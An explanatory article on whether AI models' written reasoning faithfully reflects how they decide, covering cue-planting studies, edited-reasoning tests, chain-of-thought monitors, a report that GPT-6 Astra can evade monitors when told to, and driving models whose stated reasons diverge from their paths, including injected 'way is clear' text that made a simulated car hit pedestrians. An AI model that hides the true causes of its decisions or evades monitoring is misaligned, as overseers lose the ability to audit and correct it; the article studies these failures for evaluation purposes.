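All these rates are for the chain of thought, which a product's users may never see. Young also searched the visible answers for the telltale phrases and found them in about 29%, compared with 88% of the chains of thought. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0% and 93%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the same pattern in 10,506 influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the cue only in its thinking, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the cue in neither place. Brevity may explain part of this, because an answer to an exam question doesn't need to list everything the model considered. But software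 that fills the rationale field from the visible answer will miss most of the acknowledgments the model wrote.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

AI agents get much of their information from emails, files and databases that they read through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether receiving information this way changes what a model reports. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also reveals the user's politics, either in a short summary or in raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers put the same text in the user's message in some runs and in a tool result in others.

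They asked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, which is stricter than asking whether it mentioned the preference. If $F$ is the share of answers that match the preference and $V$ is the share of those in which the model recorded the decision, the share of unreported matches is

$$F(1 - V)$$

For example, if half the answers match and the model records its decision in 60% of those, 20% of all answers match without any record of why.

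All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded the decision less often when given raw material than when given a summary. Unreported matches were 3 to 21 points more common with tool results than with user messages.

Instructions did not reliably improve reporting. When the prompt told the models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap between reporting of cues in tool results and in user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at reporting cues in user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

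Some of the unreported matches may be coincidences. Each scenario came with cues for both sides of an issue, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would still match it half the time. In the four main conditions, 43% to 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had stayed uncommitted without a cue, but a model that samples its words at random may take a side on one run and not on another. If a cue in a tool result has less influence, a larger share of the matches will be coincidences, and a model that reports no tailoring in those cases is right. This could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, given how consistent the result was across models.

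The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read whole transcripts and score how much each answer was tailored to the user. Given one tailored and one untailored transcript, it scored the tailored one higher 71 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the chain of thought improved these figures by less than two percentage points, and for tool results the improvement was indistinguishable from zero.

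Planted cues are artificial and may provoke behaviour that ordinary use would not. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. In one kind it found, the model reaches its answer through a blatantly illogical step that it presents as sound. Human checkers confirmed such errors in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 of 114 for the same model with extended thinking, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. The paper suggests that the stronger models know these steps are illogical, because they flagged them when rereading their work in a separate session. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, also flagged illogical steps in 40 of the 56 other questions, so its flagging of the 13 is weak evidence that it knew.

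### Editing the reasoning

A cue test shows what the model left out, but not whether the reasons it wrote affected its answer. To test that, the experimenter has to change the reasons.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of whether changing a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning changes its answers. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures, got 7.2% and chose the matching option. The experimenters then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so the written figure had affected its answer.

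They also cut the reasoning off early, replaced it with rows of dots, and had another model reword it. The dots allowed the same extra computation as a longer text but did not improve accuracy, so the words seem to matter. Rewording hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the particular phrasing did not carry hidden information useful to the model.

The effect of cutting the reasoning varied widely between subjects. Having the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. The model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly with or without reasoning, so the reasoning was of little use there. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion did. Models also depended less on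 their written reasoning for easier sums than for harder ones.

That pattern is a problem for anyone who wants trustworthy rationales from capable models, but it came from a single family of proprietary models. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested whether it holds for other families. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) used the same four edits to test whether models depend more on written reasoning in languages with less training text. Its estimates are mostly small and change sign from one edit to another.

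Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied a harsher edit to an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The procedure inverts the first step of the agent's reasoning, lets the agent write the remaining steps again, and compares the new answer $a^*$ with the original answer $a$. A second model rates their similarity $S$ from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

A score near 0 means that the answer barely changed after the contradiction, which Khanzadeh counts as a violation. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, but it reached nearly the same answer as before, with a similarity of 0.97 and so a score of 0.03. Khanzadeh reports violation rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics, and concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is "Reasoning Theater".

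The paper describes a set of 500 queries but reports its overall violation rate of 77% from 30 audited traces. The rates for the three subjects can't come from 30 traces with one verdict each, because rates that round to 96%, 92% and 20% need at least 23, 12 and 5 traces respectively, or 40 in total. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its numbers warrant caution.

A more basic problem is that the score compares only the answers. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original view. If the agent writes that the premise about global warming is wrong and then answers correctly, its visible reasoning does lead to the answer, but the score still counts this as a violation.

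Even without visible correction, an unchanged answer would be hard to interpret. The model may know the answer from its training and also be able to derive it in writing, and either could be enough, as with the prescription that failed both the kidney check and the allergy check. If the answer stays the same after a step is edited, it did not depend on that step, given everything else the model knew, but the original reasoning may still have contributed.

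When an edit changes the answer, the experimenter learns that the model used the text. But the model may have written that text because of something it didn't mention, such as the professor's opinion. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning, so they couldn't check their results against it.

### Tracing the computation

In a study published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside a language model as it added two numbers and compared it with the model's own description of its method. The model described the schoolbook procedure of adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens, but its internal computation used parallel routes. For 47 + 38, for instance, one route might estimate that the total is in the eighties while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 85.

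The description is plausible but unfaithful. It gives a valid method of addition that produces 85, but the model used a different one. The model probably learned to describe addition from texts written by people and learned to add separately, by whatever means gave correct answers in training. If so, the mismatch did not come from deception, and asking the model to be honest would not have improved the description.

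An auditor can't infer much from this addition example about a refused payment or a held prescription. Addition is unusually easy to trace because it has a known right answer and few steps. The model also described its method after using it, unlike in a chain of thought, which can influence the answer. And the tracing tool simplifies the computation, so a mismatch between the trace and the model's description could in principle come from the tool.

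Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied a cruder tool, the "logit lens", to reasoning that comes before the answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens converts the state of an intermediate layer into the words the model would be most likely to produce if that layer were the last. Zaman and Srivastava planted the professor's suggestion and selected chains of thought that contained no word from it. Words related to the suggestion still appeared inside the models, particularly near the word "answer", after contrasting words such as "however" and at the start of numbered steps.

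So the cue was present in the computation while the model wrote text that omitted it. The lens cannot show whether the cue affected that text, because a word can appear inside the model without affecting the output.

### An omitted cue and a working reason

To find out, Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which the professor's suggestion could reach the answer. It could act on the answer directly, or it could change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the cue, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought the model writes for each. Let $p$ be the probability of the answer the professor favours. The direct effect adds the cue but keeps the old reasoning:

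$$p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

The indirect effect removes the cue but keeps the reasoning that it produced:

$$p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

In a made-up example, the professor's answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the cue while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 25%, and using the new reasoning without the cue raises it from 10% to 40%. The cue's direct effect is then 15 percentage points, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 30. The new reasoning therefore changes the probability more than the cue does directly, even though it never mentions the professor.

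The experimenters found indirect effects of this kind with the professor's suggestion in all three of the small models they tested, on all three sets of questions. The balance between the direct and indirect routes varied by cue. An answer written into the question's metadata mostly acted directly, and the reasoning seemed to have little influence, while a pattern of black squares beside the right answers mostly acted through the reasoning.

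They conclude that when a chain of thought omits a cue that influenced the model, the rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answer. In their small models, at least 80% of influenced answers came with a chain of thought that omitted the cue. Replacing the chain of thought with dots changed many of these answers, up to 60% for one model and cue. They also adjusted a model's parameters to make it forget individual reasoning steps, and found steps that mattered to the answer in at least half of the cases they could test on Llama-3.2-3B. They suggest that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because any short account of a large computation has to leave things out.

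This is a good argument that the text affects the answer, but it is less reassuring for an audit. The professor's suggestion produced an argument for D, and the argument produced the answer D. A log of the argument therefore contains a real cause of the decision but omits why the model argued for D. This kind of omission can do as much harm as a false reason. If a lender's agent reads an applicant's surname and then writes a sincere argument about late payments that influences the decision, an investigator looking for discrimination still needs to know about the surname.

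Zaman and Srivastava also show that a model which omits the cue once may mention it if asked again. They generated up to 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of 16 mentions the cue. For one model, when the cue was the professor's suggestion, that chance was close to 90%. But a decision record normally keeps only one response, and if each response had the same independent chance of mentioning the cue, a chance of about 13% would be enough to produce the 90% figure.

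Their automatic judge of whether a text mentioned the cue was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on texts that contained no word from the cue, and their findings held.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) takes the opposing side and objects to treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model. It estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them this way. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because a text can help cause an answer and still explain it badly, and Zaman and Srivastava say they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

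### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to use a simple cue such as "the professor thinks it's D". METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested cues that take more thought to use. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or in a riddle inside an email. The models could not decipher the hidden answers without writing out their reasoning.

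In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. This standard is more lenient than the one in the earlier tests because a model can pass by showing its working without mentioning the clue. In METR's illustration, the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2. A model that writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to the 16 and answers 23, passes because its working is visible, even though it made up the dream. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. In the dream example, a reason code that classified the calculation would be right, but one that classified the source of the answer would be wrong.

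METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without one. At those rates, most alarms could still be false where misconduct is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones.

The setting also made detection easier. The problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a real solution stood out. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. In a loan decision, a respectable reason is nearly always available, so an improper influence doesn't leave a similar gap in the stated reasoning.

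METR's result nevertheless fits well with Lanham's algebra problems and the mathematics cases in Project Ariadne. Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. This favours using written reasoning to investigate elaborate misbehaviour, such as the attack on Hugging Face, where agents planned in writing over long transcripts. The pattern is less encouraging for reason codes, because many decisions in an audit log are simple approvals and refusals that a capable model could probably make without written reasoning.

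### GPT-6 Astra

The line between tasks that need written reasoning and tasks that don't will probably move from where METR found it in 2025. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Monitorability here means how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing, a looser requirement than faithfulness.

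In its safety overview, OpenAI states that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that the model can do so, but not how often it does in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports the company's statement that Astra cannot yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems, though it is improving. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evasion in some tests.

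METR's explanation would predict this pattern if models can do more without writing it down. An organisation that has validated a model's rationales would therefore need to repeat the tests when it changes models, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

### Choosing from a fixed list

All of these experiments examined free text rather than reasons a model chose from a fixed list, so their rates do not apply directly to model-written codes.

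A list of reasons could make matters worse if it omits the true cause. The six types of reason in Sato's draft, for example, do not include deferring to someone's opinion. A model swayed by the professor would have no accurate choice, so it would probably declare an inference. The code would then leave out the professor's influence, which the chain of thought might at least have mentioned in passing.

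But a list could also help, because an entry such as "relied on another person's stated opinion" would show the model that possibility when it reports. A list would also remove the disagreement between Young's two judges, because a program can compare a code with the planted cue without interpreting prose.

The cue test would need little change. The experimenter would plant the professor's opinion, collect the cases in which the answer switched, and count how often the model picked the entry for another person's opinion. The experimenter would also need cases where the professor endorsed an answer the model had already given without the cue, since the opinion was probably not needed there. If the model picked the entry in 70% of the switched cases but also in 65% of the others, the code would record little more than that the prompt contained a professor's opinion. Asking the same questions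 with a free-text reason would show whether the list improved on prose, and running both versions with the reason before the action and after it would show whether the order matters.

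## Stated reasons and actual manoeuvres in driving models

Some driving models already work with something close to a fixed list of reasons. Alpamayo-R1, which the chipmaker Nvidia introduced in 2025, takes in camera images, writes a driving decision with the reason for it, and then plans a path for the next six seconds. Nvidia built the model's training sentences around a closed list of decisions. Driving models are also convenient to test because a path is a series of positions, so an experimenter who edits the stated reason can measure in metres how far the path moves. With an exam question, the experimenter can see only whether the answer changes.

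### Fifteen driving decisions

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) lists seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. The speed decisions are to keep to a target speed, follow the vehicle ahead, adjust to a feature of the road, look for a gap, accelerate to overtake, yield to another road user, and stop for something fixed, such as a red light. The steering decisions include keeping to the lane, nudging sideways within it, changing lanes and turning. Each training example has at most one speed decision and one steering decision.

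Several of these decisions produce the same motion. A car slows down whether it is following a slow lorry, yielding to a pedestrian or stopping at a light, so naming the decision already gives part of the reason. The rest comes from a second, open-ended list of "causal factors", such as the colour of a traffic light or the position of a pedestrian. The finished sentence combines the two, as in "stop because the light ahead is red". Software could easily turn the decision into a model-written code, but the causal factor would need more interpretation.

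The labelling procedure is designed to keep hindsight out of the reasons. Annotators work from a moment in the video that is usually about half a second before the car responds to something. They first list the relevant factors visible in the two seconds before that moment, then watch the next six seconds and choose the decision the car carried out. This order prevents a pedestrian who appears later from becoming the reason for earlier braking. Annotators must also prefer immediate causes to background conditions. If the car is second in a queue at a red light, for example, the reason is the stopped car in front, not the light. Language models such as GPT-5 label further clips in a similar way, and the full set contains 700,000 clips.

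The annotators do not know why the original driver braked, so they infer a reason from the scene and the car's motion. The training data therefore consists of plausible rationales for someone else's driving. A model can learn to write equally plausible rationales without its own path depending on them. Nvidia's researchers acknowledge that this stage of training does not enforce agreement between the reason and the path.

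### A reward for agreement

They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same scene and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score depends on whether the planned path agrees with the text. A program converts the path into basic motions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the program can't identify a decision in the text.

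Another AI model grades the reason from 0 to 5 against a reference sentence, and a separate reward depends on the safety and quality of the path. Nvidia tested combinations of these rewards on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the driving model.

| Training | Grade for reason (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Average path error (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
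| With reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| With rewards for the reason and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| With rewards for the reason, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

When Nvidia rewarded a driving model only for its stated reasons, the grades for those reasons rose by almost half, but the reasons matched the car's path less often. Someone reading the logged reasons without the paths would have seen only the improvement.

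The agreement reward fixed that, but it checks only the decision, not the stated reason for it. If the model writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian but the car stops because of a parked lorry, the reward is still 1. It is also 1 if the model derives the path directly from the images and writes a sentence that happens to predict it. Training can therefore raise agreement either by making the path follow the text or by making the text predict the path better.

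### How the text reaches the planner

A written reason can affect the path only if the part of the model that plans the path has access to the reason. In Alpamayo, a language model first writes the reason in about 40 tokens. A second network, the "action expert", then starts with random values for acceleration and steering and refines them over several steps into a path. At each step it can use the language model's stored internal state, which covers the images, the car's recent motion and the reason. The reason can therefore influence the path, but the action expert could also plan the path from the images without using the reason.

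AutoVLA, another driving model, generates the reason and the path in a single sequence. Each path token stands for a short movement, and the model predicts it from everything earlier in the sequence, including the reason.

ORION connects its stated decisions to manoeuvres less directly. Its language model describes the scene, identifies important objects, and then states a driving decision. The planner receives a "planning token" instead of these answers. The token is a list of numbers into which the model compresses what it has processed, and the meaning of the stated decision may be lost in the compression.

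Some models, such as OmniDrive, plan the path without using the generated reasoning, so no edit to the text could change it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) therefore left OmniDrive out of their experiments at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5 had been through reinforcement learning, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 they used had not, so it had never received the agreement reward.

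### Contradicting the stated decision

The KAIST researchers applied the kind of edited-reasoning test that others had used on language models. They kept the images the same, edited the reason, and had the model plan the path again. Three of the edits changed the decision stated in the reason. In the first, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left. In the second, a fixed template negated it, and in the third, the researchers swapped in a decision from another scene. Of two further edits, one deleted the text and the other replaced it with dots of the same length.

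Any change in wording might shift the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If $d_T(s)$ is the average distance between the original path in scene $s$ and the path after edit $T$, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

For example, if a paraphrase moves the path by 0.2 m and a contradiction moves it by 0.5 m, the contradiction's effect counts as 0.3 m. The researchers then compared this effect with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives each effect as a percentage of that movement, calculated from the averages of both over 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset and 349 real driving events in PhysicalAI-AV.

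| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Dots | Decision swapped | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

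Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its content did. ORION's negative figure means that a contradictory decision moved its path slightly less than a harmless paraphrase did. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason made almost no difference, perhaps because the action expert could rely on the images instead, but all three changes of decision moved its path. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three changes.

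The researchers conclude that the reasons are weakly coupled to the driving, because even the largest effect of a changed decision was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is demanding, since blanking the cameras removes the model's whole view of the road, while the edit changes one decision. On average, changing the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path 2.1 m further than paraphrasing it did. A sideways shift of that size would put a car partly in the next lane.

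### Removing the truck

Editing the reason shows whether the path depends on the text. Testing whether the path depends on what the text names requires changing the scene, so Manalu and colleagues removed the cited object from the camera images. They used editing software that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded images in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, and had each model write a new reason and plan a new path.

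The new reasons no longer cited the missing object, so the text responded to the change in the scene, but the path did not always change with it. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision was to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck gone, the stated decision was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path hardly changed. This suggests that the path had not depended on the truck, even though the truck was there and the original reason was plausible. The researchers found such cases by inspection and do not report how common they were.

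AutoVLA's unedited path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the half expected by chance.

The figures for Alpamayo may be too low, because a check that looks only at where a path ends could count an accurate statement as a contradiction. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of its initial heading. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case like this from Alpamayo 1.5. The stated decision was to nudge left, and the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. But relative to the centre of the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left. AutoVLA's left and right paths on DriveLM ended about 7 m apart at the median,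 so many of its statements probably described full turns, which are harder to confuse with the bend of a road.

### Shuffled words

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report experiments at Uber on ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated scenes. As a control, they fed each model's own text back to it through their editing procedure, and its path did not change in any of 24 experiments.

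ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its planned speed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. This at first made it look like the most trustworthy of the three models. But when the researchers wrote texts to make it brake on an empty road, none made it brake more than usual, and the only handwritten text that did told it to accelerate.

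They then took a text that ORION had produced while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on the empty road. The text shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds at 81.9% of the planning steps, by an average of 0.44 m. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, the text still shortened the distance at 81.4% of steps, by an average of 0.43 m. A text consisting only of the word "depicts", repeated many times, had almost twice the effect of the original.

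ORION's text therefore affects the path, but apparently through word patterns that have little to do with meaning. Deleting the text would have shown only that it had some influence, which an auditor might have mistaken for evidence that the stated reason was faithful. An intervention test on a written reason needs one control that keeps the words but makes them meaningless, and another that paraphrases them.

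Alpamayo 1.5's plans changed with the meaning of the inserted text. On the same empty road, a text about a pedestrian reduced the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 m on average, a text about a car reduced it by 0.39 m, and an instruction to accelerate increased it by 0.08 m. Each change is small, but the model keeps making new plans as it drives. When the researchers inserted the text about a car at every step, the vehicle was 20 m behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. The effects on Alpamayo-R1's individual plans were three to five times weaker.

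The researchers also placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the way was clear. Without the inserted text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Four runs per condition is a small number, but it makes sense that a planner using both images and text would be less affected by false text when the obstacle is more obvious.

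### Whether the findings conflict

KAIST's researchers describe the coupling between reasons and paths as weak, while Uber's researchers call it strong for Alpamayo 1.5. Their measurements agree more than their conclusions do, since both groups found that the text's meaning affected Alpamayo 1.5 more than Alpamayo-R1 and had little or no effect on ORION. ORION's path did move when KAIST's template negated the model's decision, but Uber's results with shuffled text suggest that the template's wording could have caused this regardless of its meaning.

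Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how studies measure the effect of a false reason. The effect on a single plan is modest compared with that of losing the cameras. Over a whole drive, it can leave a car 20 m behind or lead it to hit someone.

Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real video, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar computer graphics may have weakened its vision and made the text more influential. They therefore treat their measured effects as an upper limit. The KAIST experiments used real video in Alpamayo 1.5's native format, and changing the text's meaning still changed the model's path. The text's influence is therefore unlikely to be caused by the simulator alone, although crashes might be rarer with real images.

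A third result comes from *Lost in Fog* (2026), in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor input to Alpamayo-R1. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the path deviated 5.3 times more when the stated reason changed than when it didn't. Disturbing the images could change both the reason and the path, so this is not necessarily strong evidence that the reason drives the path.

Suppose light fog moves the path by 0.2 m in each of 100 runs and heavy fog moves it by 2 m in each of another 100, whatever the text says. The reason changes in 10 of the light-fog runs and 90 of the heavy-fog runs. The average movement in the runs with a changed reason is

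$$\frac{10 \times 0.2 + 90 \times 2}{100} = 1.82 \text{ m}$$

and in the runs with an unchanged reason it is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 2}{100} = 0.38 \text{ m}$$

In this made-up example, the path moves nearly five times as far when the reason changes, even though the reason has no effect on it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the foggy images and restore the original reason. In the KAIST tests, which left the images unchanged, only one of the three changes of decision moved Alpamayo-R1's path much. The common cause therefore probably accounts for much of the 5.3, though not necessarily all. Whichever explanation is right, a change in the stated reason could still be a useful warning that the sensors are working poorly.

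*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the things a driver can see by their causal role. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about such scenes and 1,000 reference paths for altered versions of them, such as one in which the light is red.

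The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. When a question altered the scene, models tended either to overreact or to keep the path they had planned for the original. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan significantly better paths, but with so few models, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. Even if there were no correlation across models, a particular model's written reasons could still affect its own path. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, could misjudge causes in many scenes and still act on what it writes.

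Manalu and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work by Song and co-authors, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Models trained without it could still plan well, and Song and co-authors suggested that the reasoning was a by-product. But a model trained without reasoning may learn another way to plan, so its success doesn't show whether a model that does write reasons uses them.

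### Agreement is not causation

The two types of test can give opposite results for the same model. The next table shows how often the stated and planned manoeuvres agreed, and the range of effects from KAIST's three changes of decision.

| Model | Agreement of stated and planned manoeuvre | Effect of changing the decision (% of camera effect) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89–93% (left or right) | 0.5 to 10.1 |
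| ORION | 74–100% (speed) | −0.7 to 4.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 46% (left or right) | 14.5 to 19.5 |

The agreement figures come from different tests, so they don't give a fair ranking. But in these tests, the two models with high agreement responded less to a changed decision.

A reason and a path can agree without either influencing the other. If a red light leads the model to write "slow down" and separately leads the planner to brake, the two will match at nearly every junction, but replacing the sentence would not change the path. A path can also respond to the text and still disagree with it, because of timing or because the images also influence the path. Nguyen and colleagues saw Alpamayo slow to a crawl well before a hazard while it kept writing that it should slow down, which their method could count as disagreement.

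Someone reading a decision record therefore learns more when the stated and actual manoeuvres differ than when they match, because a match does not establish what caused the manoeuvre. A mismatch shows that the record describes the wrong manoeuvre, just as the agent's report of searching in Montreal was wrong because it had searched in Ashburn.

Checking whether the stated reason agrees with the path may still catch dangerous plans. Yu and colleagues' DriveAlignBench contains 150 pairs of reasons and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced while driving in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real journeys. Annotators first judged each reason without using the path. A reliable reason had to cite things that the images supported, propose a safe manoeuvre, and connect the two logically.

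Of the 150 reasons, 50 (33.3%) were unreliable. In 43 of these, the images did not support what the model had written. For example, one reason was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons for keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, while reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 consistent ones (3%). These percentages are based on only nine unsafe paths, and one annotator labelled most of the pairs. The researchers also chose scenes for variety, so the rates don't describe everyday driving. The difference is still large enough to justify reviewing inconsistent plans. As a safety alarm, inconsistency would raise many false alarms, since 19 of the 26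 inconsistent paths were safe. It would also miss some unsafe plans, because five of the 15 in a separate set matched the text.

Inconsistency is hard to detect automatically. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the matching rule in Nvidia's reward from its published description, and their version found only 9 of the 26 inconsistent paths while wrongly flagging 13 consistent ones. They caution that their version may differ from the original, but if Nvidia's own program is similarly inaccurate, the reward will often have missed inconsistent paths and penalised consistent ones.

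Giving a language model the path's position relative to the lane worked better. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this method found 21 of the 26 and wrongly flagged four. Speed is another obstacle, because the driving model makes a new plan ten times a second. Of the judges timed, the two that reasoned in text took several seconds or longer per plan. The only one that came close to ten plans a second found 23 of the 26 but wrongly flagged 22.

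### Better driving with the same reasons

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's driving without improving its stated reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which Yu and colleagues summarise, Foutter and co-authors distinguish reasoning that helps a model perform a task from reasoning that is faithful to how it decides. When people evaluated Alpamayo models, reinforcement learning had often improved the paths while the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

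This seems at odds with Nvidia's own figures, in which the average grade for the reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5. The choice of grader may explain part of the difference. Nvidia used an AI model that compared each reason with a reference sentence, and during training it rewarded the driving model for high grades from a similar grader. People who look at the scene may notice faults that such a grader misses.

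Foutter and co-authors then trained for faithfulness directly, using a reward from a critic model trained to judge the reasoning. The effect depends on the critic's training data. A critic trained only on reasons and their accompanying paths can reward agreement between the two, which is already common in ORION. To reward paths that depend on the reason, the critic would need to be trained on cases in which someone changed the reason and recorded what happened to the path.

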